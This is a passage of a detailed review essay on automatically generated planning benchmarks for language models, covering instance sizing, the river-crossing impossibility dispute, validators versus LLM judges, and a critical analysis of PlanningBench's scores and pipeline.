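Katz and colleagues also ran AutoToS and ENHSP, a planner for problems with numbers, on much larger instances. Both did well on small instances, began to struggle at around 8 numbers and recovered at around 20. The same dip appeared in the problems from all three generators, so the rule for choosing targets did not cause the dip. Katz and colleagues say they cannot explain it.

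One likely reason is that the number of solutions grows along with the number of expressions to try. The formula in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* gives 7,680 ways to order, bracket and combine four numbers, and about 31 million for six, before duplicates and invalid calculations are removed. Problems in the middle range have many expressions to search, but their solutions are still scarce. Problems with more than 20 numbers may have so many solutions that a search soon finds one. Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, found that the chance that a random target can be reached changes sharply as the set of numbers grows. This related effect does not directly explain the dip, because generated problems always have a solution.

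Whatever the cause, a benchmark whose "hard" level used 25 numbers could be easier for these solvers than one that used 10. Katz and colleagues tested language models only on 4 to 10 numbers to save computation, so it is unknown whether the models' performance also recovers with more numbers.

They also claim that Countdown is NP-complete, and *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* repeats the claim. But the proof in their paper, last revised in April 2026, has a gap. It uses inputs of the form eˣ because multiplying them adds their exponents, which turns a question about sums into one about products. eˣ is irrational for every positive whole number x, whereas the generator and the game use whole numbers. Using 2ˣ instead would give whole numbers, but 2ˣ takes about x binary digits to write, so when x is large the translated problem becomes too long for the proof to work. The claim may still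 be true, though even a correct proof would reveal little about problems with ten numbers.

### Letting planners choose the sizes

If size is a poor guide to difficulty, one can measure difficulty by running solvers. Autoscale, a tool by Torralba, Seipp and Sievers (2021), in *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, does this with classical planners. An earlier paper by the same team, *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning*, explains why badly chosen sizes can mislead. It compares three planners on the old competition problems and on a new set with 30 problems per domain:

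| Planner | Nomystery, old | Nomystery, new | Rovers, old | Rovers, new | Woodworking, old | Woodworking, new | Total, old | Total, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 11 | 25 | 40 | 22 | 50 | 18 | 101 | 65 |
| DecStar | 20 | 30 | 40 | 18 | 50 | 27 | 110 | 75 |
| OLCFF | 12 | 24 | 40 | 21 | 50 | 30 | 102 | 75 |

DecStar looks best on the old problems, but only because two of the three domains are too easy to show differences between the planners. On the new problems, each planner does best in one of the domains.

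Torralba and colleagues want each domain to have some problems that every planner solves, some that none solves, and a smooth increase in difficulty in between. Suppose planner B is twice as fast as planner A, but each problem takes three times as long as the one before. If A needs 250 seconds for its last solved problem, it would need 750 for the next one and B would need 375. With a limit of 300 seconds, both fail, and the score doesn't show that B is faster. So they aim for running times that grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 from one problem to the next.

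The designer of a domain first specifies which settings can grow and how fast. For example, a delivery domain might start with two packages and one truck, then add a package at every step and a truck at every other step. An optimiser tries many such sequences, runs a basic planner and one to three strong ones with a three-minute limit, and penalises sequences whose running times jump or stall. A second program picks 30 problems from the best sequences. It requires at least one that the basic planner can solve in under 30 seconds, and favours sequences that end with a problem that would take well over the usual time limit to solve. Finally, the generator makes new problems with the chosen settings and different random seeds, so that the test isn't tuned to particular instances.

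In the old Blocksworld set, all eight planners solved all 35 problems. In the new set, they solved between 7 and 24 of 30, and 27 of the 28 pairs of planners got different scores. Across 26 domains, more pairs got different scores on the new set than on the old one in 21 domains, and fewer did in 4. The new set didn't help in Miconic, where every planner still solved every problem.

These sizes suit planners but may suit language models badly. Corrêa and colleagues found that LAMA solved 15 of 45 Spanner tasks while GPT-5 solved them all, so problems that get steadily harder for LAMA may not get any harder for GPT-5. In principle, Autoscale could use language models as its solvers, but running them on thousands of candidate problems would be expensive. The resulting benchmark would also favour models whose weaknesses differ from those of the models that set the sizes. Torralba and colleagues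 reduce this risk for planners by using only the best time on each problem, rather than each planner's individual results.

### Settings other than size

Generators for everyday or business tasks often have several settings. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) describes NL2Flow, which generates workflow problems that a software assistant might face. Each action needs certain inputs and produces certain outputs. The assistant can ask the user for some missing values but has to run actions to get others. In a simple problem, one action produces v1, another turns v1 into v2, and the goal is to run a third action that needs v2.

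NL2Flow has six settings:

- the number of available actions (2 to 5)
- the number of inputs and outputs per action (1 to 3)
- the share of actions that depend on another action's output (four levels from 0 to 1)
- the share of values that the assistant may ask for (three levels)
- the number of goals (1 or 2)
- how values may be copied from one variable to another, which Kang switched off

The five active settings allow 288 combinations. Kang aimed for ten different problems from each valid combination and got 2,296 in total. The problems are easy, with shortest plans of at most eight steps. On the solvable ones, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a working plan about 85 percent of the time and a shortest plan 69 percent.

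All the models were poor at recognising problems with no solution, which arise when a needed value can neither be requested nor produced. Llama 3.3 70B was better at this than the others, so it scored highest when Kang counted solvable and unsolvable problems together. Which model does best on a generated benchmark can therefore depend on how many unsolvable problems the benchmark contains.

Kang then used regression to see which settings made problems harder. The length of the shortest plan was the best predictor of failure for most models, but for several it had no significant effect. Changing the prompt from a wordy description to a short list also changed which settings mattered. A label such as "five actions, high dependence" therefore describes how a problem was made but doesn't determine how hard it is for a given model. Kang tested old, open models without long reasoning, and the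 pattern might be more regular in current models.

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) makes an existing problem harder by adding rules. The generator first samples a start and a goal, and a planner finds a shortest plan. The generator then looks for a rule that this plan breaks. It keeps the rule only if the problem still has a solution, the shortest plan gets longer and no other rule already implies it. Finally, templates turn the whole problem into English.

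In one example, an agent in a small grid of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions if it goes through a green door. LexiCon adds three constraints: the green door must stay locked, the agent must be in room 1 at some point, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that point or later. The shortest plan now has 14 actions and takes the agent through two other doors.

Mantenoglou and colleagues used 30 problems for each number of rules in each of five domains. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76 percent of the problems with one rule. With 3, 5, 7 and 10 rules, the figure was 30, 26, 10 and 0 percent. The difference between 30 and 26 percent is a single problem, and a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent, but the overall decline is far too large to be chance.

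However, each added rule also lengthens the shortest plan and the prompt, so the rules themselves may not be what makes these problems hard. To separate these effects, we would need problems without rules whose shortest plans are just as long. The scoring is also stricter than in PlanBench's main test, because a working plan does not count if it is even one step longer than necessary.

LexiCon calls itself "future-proof" because rules can be added as models improve. Making a problem takes between 1 and 100 seconds, about a tenth of the time the tested models needed to solve one, so a generator could prepare the next problem while a model works on the current one. But the planner has to find the shortest plan for each problem before it can be used. Problems too hard for the planner can't be scored this way, and Kang notes the same limit for NL2Flow. Bohnet and colleagues avoided this limit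 by building Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan follows from a formula, which works only for problems with a very regular structure.

### Describing the problems in logic

Müller and colleagues let the user describe the problems they want in first-order logic, which can state that something holds for every block or for at least one. The user can then make requests like "all blocks start on the table and end in one tower", which a setting such as "20 blocks" can't express. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, edits an existing generator so that it produces only matching problems. To test it, they generate about 2,500 problems and use Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to look for violations. The language model receives any errors and tries again, up to ten times.

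In three domains this took 6 to 21 minutes and produced generators with no detected errors. The language model doesn't have to be reliable, because every problem goes through the same checks again before use. Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, had earlier generated problems without a language model, directly from a formal description of which problems are legal.

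Targeted problems can expose weaknesses that random ones don't. In Satellite, where satellites have to take pictures, Müller and colleagues asked for problems with at least one instrument already switched on. A Python program that a language model had written for the domain now solved only 40 to 80 percent of the problems, because it could fail when an instrument was on at the start. A planner and a trained neural network solved nearly all of them.

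The same experiment exposed a gap in the checking. The edited generator also gave each required picture a satellite with the right instrument, already assigned to calibrate in the right direction. The request didn't include this, and it made the problems easier. Z3 can confirm that each problem meets the request, but not that the problems cover everything the request allows. The checks also don't test whether a starting state is physically possible. Müller and colleagues have not seen floating blocks, but their tests would not catch them.

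The evaluation method would also be useful for language models. It starts with small problems, estimates the success rate at each size with a margin of error, and moves on to larger problems until the rate stays below 30 percent. The resulting curve shows where a solver begins to fail, which a single average over a fixed mix of sizes does not show.

### Duplicates and capped plans

Generators often produce copies of a problem that differ only in the names of the objects. Kang gives each NL2Flow problem a hash, a short code computed from its content, to filter out copies. A hash finds renamed copies only if the generator first puts the names into a standard order. A more thorough method turns each problem into a graph, with points for objects and facts and lines between them, and checks whether two graphs have the same structure. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) does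 this for three domains, taking about 12 milliseconds per comparison on a laptop. At that speed, comparing all pairs among 600 problems would take about 36 minutes.

Researchers sometimes try to separate training and test problems by size, for example by training on 3 to 7 blocks and testing on 7 to 20. Katz and colleagues point out in a position paper that this can fail if the generator also limits plan length. Moving a block takes two actions, so a ten-step plan can move at most five blocks. In a 20-block problem, at least 15 blocks then never need to move, and the solution looks much like those from training. The longer prompt may still make the problem harder to read, but the planning is no harder. Reporting the length of the shortest plans along with the number of objects would reveal this.

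### The river-crossing dispute

The best-known case of impossible test problems is in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and reported that their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models did worst on this puzzle and solved no instance with more than five pairs.

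Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the full rule: two seats are enough for up to three pairs, three seats for up to five, and four seats for any number. A 1998 list by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, reproduced in *LLM+AL* (2025), already notes the limit of five for missionaries and cannibals, a similar puzzle in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves this limit.

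The proof also applies to Apple's puzzle, which uses actors and agents. In a legal position, if a bank has any agents, every actor there is with their own agent, so the actors never outnumber the agents on that bank. Any solution to Apple's puzzle would therefore also solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, so if that puzzle has no solution, neither does Apple's.

The smallest impossible case shows how such a proof works. With four pairs and two seats, there are 26 allowed positions. Only 11 can be reached from the start, the finish is in a separate group of 11, and the other four connect to no other position. A generator could run this check instantly.

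A widely shared reply, partly written by the language model Claude 4 Opus, objected that models had scored zero on these problems even if they correctly recognised them as impossible. The Decoder reported that the reply was never meant as a genuine rebuttal, but the objection is sound. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the experiment with only solvable problems and found that models could solve those with more than 100 pairs.

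Large problems are easy when the boat has four seats. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Everyone is always with their own partner, so the rule about agents is never broken, and 100 pairs can cross in 197 trips without any search. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues similarly call cases with six or more pairs less suitable for testing planning. They now consider only smaller cases and reply that their finding still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

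The reply is fair but limited. Three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat, so those failures are real, at least for the models of early 2025. But they don't support the broader claim that performance collapses as problems get more complex. The number of pairs doesn't measure complexity here, since 100 pairs with four seats need no search, while three pairs with two seats need careful search.

Lawrence Chan's *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises Shojaee and colleagues for passing over mundane explanations in favour of more interesting ones. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the river crossing with three pairs. They attribute this to a lack of river-crossing examples on the internet. A simpler possibility is that the Tower of Hanoi has a fixed procedure that works for any number of disks,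 while the small river crossings require search.

Later generators avoid this mistake. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), for example, uses the same puzzle but chooses boat sizes for which a solution exists. Impossible problems can still be useful, as in Kang's study and the tests of o1-preview, as long as the evaluator knows which ones they are and accepts "no plan exists" as the right answer.

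### What a validator leaves open

When VAL accepts a plan, it has shown that the plan works for the given PDDL problem. This is much stronger evidence than an LLM judge's opinion, but some generators don't use a proper validator. NL2Flow uses PDDL features that VAL doesn't support, so Kang had to check plans indirectly, by turning each one into a new planning problem and running a planner on it. LexiCon's checker replaces an action that doesn't match the required format with the most similarly spelled legal one. This corrects typing errors, but it could also turn a wrong action into a right one, because names like "room_1" and "room_2" differ by a single character. The position paper by Katz and colleagues adds that checkers written for a single task may not test whether each action is allowed, and gives the original Tree of Thoughts code as an example.

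Even a proper validator doesn't show that a plan is the shortest possible. That requires an optimal planner or a formula for the minimum length. It also doesn't check whether the PDDL problem matches the English text. Suppose the text asks for A on B and B on C, but the PDDL goal includes only A on B. A planner will find a plan for the shorter goal, and VAL will accept it even if B ends up on the table.

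Planetarium measures how often this kind of mismatch happens when language models translate planning problems into PDDL. Zuo and colleagues used templates to make 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and correct PDDL files for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified version of Floortile. To compare a model's PDDL with the correct file, their program adds every fact that the goal implies, then checks whether the two problems have the same structure. With three blocks, if A is on B and B is on C, then C must be on the table and A must be clear, so a goal that states these facts is equivalent to one that leaves them out.

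A parser could read 96.1 percent of the PDDL problems that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4 percent had a solution, but only 24.8 percent matched the description GPT-4o was meant to translate. An evaluator who relied on a planner and a validator would have accepted nearly four times as many translations as were correct.

Not all the errors were misunderstandings. GPT-4o often declared types for its objects, as many published versions of these domains do, although the versions in the prompt had none. Its accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this difference. GPT-4o is also old, and newer models probably translate better. But a validator misses mistranslations whichever model makes them, because it isn't given the English text.

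Most generated benchmarks translate in the other direction, from PDDL into English, using hand-written templates. This is safer, because a person can check a few dozen templates once, but a single mistake in a template affects every problem that uses it. If a template leaves out the rule that only clear blocks can be picked up, a model may produce invalid plans for every problem in which the rule matters, and the validator will correctly reject them.

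## Generating realistic problems with language models: the PlanningBench study

Most of the generators described so far start from a formal problem and translate it into English. Zhao and colleagues skip the formal version and have a language model write each PlanningBench problem directly in everyday language. They can therefore include tasks such as hospital rosters and exam timetables without writing a PDDL domain for each, but they can no longer use the planner and the validator.

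### From real situations to test problems

Twenty professional annotators with planning experience worked with algorithm researchers to review real planning situations and sort them into six families and 32 task types. Most task types have five to ten variants. Medical planning, for example, covers both outpatient appointments and doctors' duty schedules.

The team also listed constraints at three levels. Any workable plan must respect the basic constraints, such as time windows, capacity limits and no double-booking. Medium ones mostly add something to optimise, such as a fair spread of work. Hard ones require the planner, for instance, to recognise that no plan is possible or to repair an existing plan with as few changes as possible. In meeting planning, room capacity is a basic constraint, fairness across time zones is a medium one, and recovery when a key person drops out is a hard one.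 The lists are less varied than they look, since the medium constraints for meetings include both "Cross-Time-Zone Fairness" and "Time-Zone Fairness".

Three language models then work in a loop:

1. The Generator takes a task type and a variant, draws one to three basic constraints, up to two medium ones and at most one hard one, and writes a problem with its checklist.
2. The Responder tries to solve the problem.
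3. The Critic marks the answer against the checklist.

If the Responder meets every requirement, the pipeline generates a harder version of the problem with the same task type. If the Responder misses any requirement, the problem counts as hard enough. First drafts have on average two basic constraints and about one medium constraint, and 70 percent have no hard constraint.

To make a problem harder, the pipeline changes the probabilities of drawing each level of constraint. Let p_b, p_m and p_h be the probabilities for basic, medium and hard. The new probabilities are proportional to

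p_b × e^(−ηα), p_m × e^(ηβ), p_h × e^(ηγ)

where α, β, γ and η are positive numbers that set the size of the step. Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with η = 1 and the other three at 0.5. The first is multiplied by e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and the others by e^(0.5) = 1.649, which gives 0.303, 0.495 and 0.330. These add up to 1.128, and dividing by that total gives about (0.27, 0.44, 0.29).

The pipeline then converts the probabilities back into whole numbers of constraints. With four constraints in total, the old probabilities give 2, 1.2 and 0.8, which round to two basic, one medium and one hard. The new probabilities give 1.08, 1.75 and 1.17, which round to one basic, two medium and one hard, so the update replaces one basic constraint with a medium one.

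It cannot go much further, because problems are still limited to two medium constraints and one hard one. Once a model reliably solves problems at those limits, any extra difficulty must come from the numbers and the wording.

### A three-day production plan

Zhao and colleagues print one problem in full. A workshop with a single production line has to finish six orders in three days, with a day shift and a night shift each day. Each shift lasts eight hours, but inspection and set-up take two of them. At 30 minutes per batch, a shift can complete up to 12 batches.

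| Order | Batches | Material per batch (kg) | Due by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 10 | 8 | day 1 |
| O2 | 8 | 10 | day 1 |
| O3 | 12 | 9 | day 2 |
| O4 | 15 | 7 | day 2 |
| O5 | 11 | 9 | day 3 |
| O6 | 14 | 6 | day 3 |

Material arrives each morning, with 188 kg on day 1, 194 kg on day 2 and 174 kg on day 3. The main aim is to have as few unfinished batches as possible when orders fall due. The second is to load the six shifts as evenly as possible. Remaining ties go to the order with the earlier due date, then to the one with the lower number.

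Day 1 is the difficult part. The orders add up to 70 batches, and days 2 and 3 can hold 48, so day 1 has to produce 22. O1 and O2 account for 18 of these and use 160 kg, which leaves 28 kg for four more batches. O3 is next in line, but it needs 9 kg a batch, so only three fit and one batch would be late. O4 needs 7 kg a batch, so four fit exactly.

The table compares the reference plan with a model's failed answer.

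| Shift | Reference plan | Failed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, day | 10 of O1, 1 of O2 | 10 of O1, 2 of O2 |
| Day 1, night | 7 of O2, 4 of O4 | 6 of O2, 4 of O4 |
| Day 2, day | 12 of O3 | 12 of O3 |
| Day 2, night | 11 of O4, 1 of O5 | 11 of O4 |
| Day 3, day | 10 of O5, 2 of O6 | 11 of O5, 1 of O6 |
| Day 3, night | 12 of O6 | 12 of O6 |

The checklist requires a plan equivalent to the reference, with the same delivery days, daily material use and shift loads. The answer must also name both objectives, give a shift's capacity with and without the two lost hours, and include the words "No delay". The task as printed does not require those words, so a correct plan could lose a mark for leaving them out.

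The failed answer gets the difficult step right but later leaves a slot empty on the second night, so the last batch of O6 is late. The published error analysis also counts the use of 177 kg on day 3 as an error, since only 174 kg arrived that day. This is incorrect, because the answer had used only 185 of the 194 kg delivered on day 2, and nothing in the task stops the workshop from using the remaining 9 kg.

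This error doesn't change the verdict here, but it could change others. If the model had put one batch of O6 in the empty slot, every order would have been on time, with 177 kg used on day 3. That plan would still have missed the secondary objective, because the shift loads would have differed by two batches. But a marker who repeated the error would also have called the plan impossible. A short program that tracked the stock of material would not make this error.

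### What the models scored

The evaluation covers 467 problems and 18 model settings, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The all-pass rate is the share of problems on which an answer meets every checklist item. The average pass rate is the share of items met. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model setting | All-pass rate | Checklist items met |
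|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 63.17 | 92.35 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 58.56 | 84.60 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 58.09 | 90.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.25 | 88.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 37.13 | 80.21 |
| Qwen3-30b-moe | 12.15 | 57.40 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.27 | 30.11 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the test is far from saturated. That was true of the models they tested, but OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series.

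They also interpret the gap between the two columns as a sign that models handle requirements individually but fail to combine them into a consistent plan. Random errors alone would produce much the same gap. A model that meets each requirement 92.35 percent of the time, with errors independent of one another, would complete a six-item checklist 62 percent of the time. Models may still have trouble combining requirements, but the two averages don't show it.

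GPT-5.4 met fewer items at the high setting than at the medium one, yet completed slightly more problems. Blank answers could explain this, since a blank answer fails every item in its problem.

All-pass rates fell as checklists grew. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting completed 63.4 percent of problems with two to six items and 40.0 percent of those with 15 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 62.1 percent with a single item to 20.0 percent with 15 or more. The decline does not clearly show an effect of difficulty, because randomly scattered errors would have lowered GPT-5.4's rate further, to 30 percent or less on the longest checklists. The items on long checklists may therefore be easier than those on short ones. Gemini's results also suggest this, since it met 88 percent of items overall but only 62.1 percent of those on single-item checklists. The item on a single-item checklist probably covers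 a whole plan, as "equivalent to the reference" does. If so, an item can cover anything from one phrase to a full schedule, which makes the share of items met hard to interpret.

Longer prompts were also associated with lower scores. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 64.0 percent on the shortest group of prompts to 50.6 percent on the longest. The analysis leaves out the three levels of constraint, so it doesn't show that the pipeline's main difficulty setting makes problems harder for the tested models.

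Results also varied by task type. Across models, scores ranged from 6.7 to 80.0 percent on hiring plans and from 7.1 to 53.9 percent on power dispatch. But the study's 467 problems cover 32 types, which leaves about 15 problems per type. If the 80.0 percent score represents 12 correct out of 15, its 95 percent interval runs from 55 to 93 percent. About 15 problems are enough to distinguish a very strong model from a very weak one, but too few to support the idea that each leading model has its own set of strengths.

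For eleven of the settings, Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed answers by their main error. Wrong calculations or assignments made up between 60.9 and 83.5 percent of these failures, omitted constraints between 4.2 and 19.9 percent, and formatting errors at most 3.4 percent. The models could evidently produce the kind of answer required. The largest category is broad, though, covering errors of arithmetic, timing, allocation and logic.

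### The missing denominator

Of the 16 all-pass rates above zero, only 63.17 and 44.33 percent fit the stated total of 467 problems. Solving 295 problems gives 63.17 percent, but no whole number of solved problems gives 58.56 percent, because 273 gives 58.46 and 274 gives 58.67.

Averaging over repeated runs could produce such scores, but 58.56 percent would take at least eleven complete runs. No single total up to 754 problems fits all 16 scores. The lowest score, 0.27 percent, could be one success in 364 to 377 problems or two in 728 to 754. Each model might have had its own total if some requests failed and were left out of the count, but this is inconsistent with the error analysis, at least for the top model, GPT-5.4. Its five error shares require at least 238 failed answers, while a score of 63.17 percent on 467 problems leaves only 172.

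The true denominator therefore can't be worked out from the published numbers. This hardly affects the precision of the scores. With 370 problems instead of 467, the top score's margin of error would be 4.9 points instead of 4.4. But it makes the results harder to check. If models were given different problems or different numbers of attempts, small differences in their scores are even weaker evidence than the margins suggest.

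### How much of this is on demand

The paper presents PlanningBench as an alternative to fixed collections, but its scores come from a fixed collection of 467 problems. That collection can leak and saturate like any other. The pipeline could produce a replacement, but it would have to be checked to make sure it was equally hard.

Generating problems on demand this way would also need people. For the evaluation set, strong models wrote drafts, and annotators turned them into the final problems. In an audited batch, 86.15 percent of the generated problems needed no revision or only a minor one. The other 13.85 percent were usable only after someone corrected the source data, for example by adding a missing rule, and the annotators discarded none. These percentages are consistent with a batch as small as 65 problems, which would give the first figure a 95 percent interval of 76 to 93 percent.

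The 86.15 percent includes problems that needed "minor" revisions, which could involve changes to the checklist, so it is not the share of problems that were right as generated. Missing checklist items were among the common faults, and one missing item can let a wrong answer pass. If the audited batch was typical, a set of 500 generated problems used without review would contain at least several dozen faulty ones. The audit supports the more modest claim that language models can save annotators much of the work of writing problems.

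The loop may also favour faulty problems. It counts a problem as hard when the Critic fails the Responder's answer, but the Critic will also fail a good answer if the checklist is wrong, and the loop then keeps the problem as a hard one. Human review should catch many of these cases, but the mistaken material violation in the printed example suggests it may miss some.

PlanningBench also judges difficulty by the performance of a single model, the Responder. This was Qwen-A3B-30B, apparently the same model that is listed in the results as Qwen3-30b-moe and scored 12.15 percent. Because the pipeline keeps problems that the Responder fails, it favours models with different weaknesses. Autoscale would run the same risk if it used language models as its solvers. Low scores for the Responder, and perhaps for closely related models, are therefore partly a result of how the problems were selected.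 The large gaps between the leading models and the small Qwen models are probably real, but this selection affects their size.

### A language model as the marker

An LLM judge checks the answers to the problems, which Zhao and colleagues call automatically verifiable. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, receives the problem, the checklist and the answer, and returns a 0 or 1 for each checklist item. Zhao and colleagues also instruct it to look for implicit requirements, such as style, which gives it some freedom to add requirements of its own.

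Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this same model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 2,458 checklist items that people had already marked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge passes items that the answer meets and how often it fails items that the answer doesn't meet. GPT-OSS-120B reached 88.9 percent on research reports and 77.1 percent on long records of coding work, while human markers reached 94.5 and 90.5 percent. The best models scored close to the human markers, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.7 percent on reports and GPT-5.4 at 89.4 percent on coding.

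The answers in PlanningBench are probably much shorter than the coding records, which averaged 49,400 tokens, so the figure for reports is the better guide. Judging is harder in PlanningBench in one respect, because the judge marks the whole checklist at once. Peng and colleagues found that marking several items together saves time but is somewhat less accurate.

Under an all-pass rule, even a small rate of judging errors can lower scores a lot. If a perfect model took the test and the judge wrongly failed 7.65 percent of the items at random, the model would be credited with 92.35 percent of items and 62 percent of six-item checklists. Those are almost exactly GPT-5.4's results. GPT-5.4 surely made real mistakes too, but the two published rates aren't enough to separate a model's mistakes from the judge's.

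An error rate of that size is realistic even for a recent judge. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol marked the answers, and people re-marked a sample without seeing its verdicts. The model had wrongly failed 16 of the 202 answers that people passed, or 7.9 percent, and wrongly passed 12 of the 76 that people failed. People agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. The sample was chosen partly by verdict, so these rates may differ on the full test.

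In *Idea2Plan* (2025), by contrast, which uses yes-or-no checklists to grade research plans, every judge wrongly passed more items than it wrongly failed. Evaluators therefore can't correct every judge's scores with the same adjustment. They have to compare each judge with human markers on the task at hand.

### Marking the same answers twice

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, from December 2025 and later revised, GPT-5-mini marked the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The success rate varied by an average of 6.8 points across the seven tasks, and by as much as 12 points on the meeting problems. With 50 problems per task, 12 points is a net change of six verdicts.

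When GPT-5.4 worked with a classical planner, the average movement was 3.7 points. It was zero on three of the PlanBench sets, where the planner-backed system had solved every problem. The judge was steady when all the plans were good but not when some were wrong or unusual, which is when steadiness matters most in an evaluation.

An average range of 6.8 points over three markings corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. If marking varied as much in PlanningBench, its larger number of problems would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.3 points for each score and about 1.9 points for the gap between two models. The latter is well below the 4.61-point gap between GPT-5.4's two highest settings, but far above the 0.47-point gap between its high and medium settings.

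The same model appears much more consistent in *Rubricon* (2026), where its verdicts agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria over eight runs. There it checked one explicit criterion at a time, whereas in the planning study it compared a whole plan with a reference. Breaking a plan into a checklist probably makes marking more consistent. But even with 97.2 percent consistency per item, and with independent items, all the verdicts on a ten-item checklist would stay the same only about 75 percent of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems with a similar rule that every item must pass, raises the same concern that one changed rating could change the overall result.

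Newer models help somewhat. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found Qwen 3 more consistent than Llama 3.1, though such models still often fell short of the usual standards for reliability. Consistent judges can also be inaccurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer checklists made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people.

The planning study also objects that a judge may be unable to recognise a correct plan if it couldn't have produced one. GPT-5-mini was marking a stronger model, and GPT-OSS-120B may have been doing the same in PlanningBench, where its own planning ability wasn't measured because it isn't among the 18 tested settings. A reference answer partly compensates for this weakness. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human markers on 92.2 percent of 720 samples with a reference answer and 80.8 percent without one. PlanningBench's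 preference for problems with one best solution therefore helps its judge. A reference can mislead a judge when several plans are equally good.

### The case for programs, and its limits

Katz and colleagues warn that benchmark designers who want harder, more realistic tasks often replace correctness that anyone can check with "subjective/model-based judging". They recommend automatic validation wherever it is available. A program returns the same result for the same answer every time, and someone can find any mistake in it and re-mark every answer.

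Programs can check answers to realistic tasks. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built travel and shopping tasks around verifiable constraints, such as budgets of time and money. Mantenoglou and colleagues made LexiCon's added rules verifiable by translating them into PDDL. Much of PlanningBench could be checked by program too, since one of its basic constraints calls for structured output that is "easy to inspect programmatically". Its emphasis on explicit numbers and a single best answer further weakens the case for using an LLM judge.

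Katz and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that many real tasks have no precise definition of success. Goals shift, information is missing, and a strict test of validity may penalise a useful plan. PlanningBench includes a "low-intensity family itinerary" and asks for brief reasons behind key decisions, and no validator can check whether a reason is good. String matching is often too brittle for checking free text, so an LLM judge marks 90 of the 100 tasks in ShellBench. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) reports that the average score from three LLM judges came close to human scores on household plans.

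Katz and colleagues reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone defines them precisely, and that researchers should define them. The itinerary task can be made precise by replacing "low-intensity" with "at most three stops a day", but that changes the task, because a model can keep to the limit without being able to judge what would tire a family with small children.

Using a judge only where programs can't help also has a drawback, because the judge may be weak there. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had a language model check whether PDDL problems matched their English descriptions, which VAL can't do. The model agreed with a manual check in 13 of 24 cases, and 8 of its 12 rejections were wrong. The sample is tiny and the model, GPT-4.1-mini, is old, but the result shows that a judge needs testing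 before it replaces a validator.

Evaluators can still divide the checking between a program and a judge and report the two sets of results separately. In the production problem, a program could check the shifts, stock, due dates and loads, leaving the judge to assess little more than the stated objectives. For a fitness plan for someone with an injury, the program could count the sessions, but the judge would have to assess nearly everything else.

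## Hand-written and generated problems compared

Zhao and colleagues also used their pipeline to make training problems, which they compared with hand-written ones. They trained copies of one model, Qwen-A3B-30B, on different sets. One copy was trained on 300 generated problems. Another was trained on a similar number of problems that the same twenty annotators who had helped build PlanningBench wrote from scratch, without the pipeline or its list of constraints. They then tested each copy on TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel, two travel benchmarks from other research groups. The table gives all-pass rates in percent.

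| Test set | Before training | After human-written problems | After generated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, training part | 29.80 | 35.56 | 48.84 |
| TravelPlanner, validation part | 21.04 | 31.11 | 43.82 |
| TravelPlanner, test part | 35.72 | 34.91 | 47.93 |
| TravelPlanner, average | 28.85 | 33.86 | 46.86 |
| ChinaTravel, easy | 14.63 | 17.81 | 29.12 |
| ChinaTravel, medium | 51.37 | 51.02 | 52.78 |
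| ChinaTravel, human | 86.76 | 88.41 | 93.18 |
| ChinaTravel, average | 50.92 | 52.41 | 58.36 |

The averages overstate the gain from the human-written problems. They count the three parts of *TravelPlanner* (2024) equally, although the training part has only 45 requests and the validation part 180, compared with 1,000 in the test part. If every request counts equally, the human-written problems raised the rate by about one point, from 33.3 to 34.4 percent, and the generated problems raised it to 47.4 percent. On the test part alone, the gain from generated problems is more than five standard errors, but that standard error accounts only for the choice of test requests. The model seems to have been trained only once on each set, and results can vary a lot between training runs, as Belcamino and colleagues found when they fine-tuned their own model.

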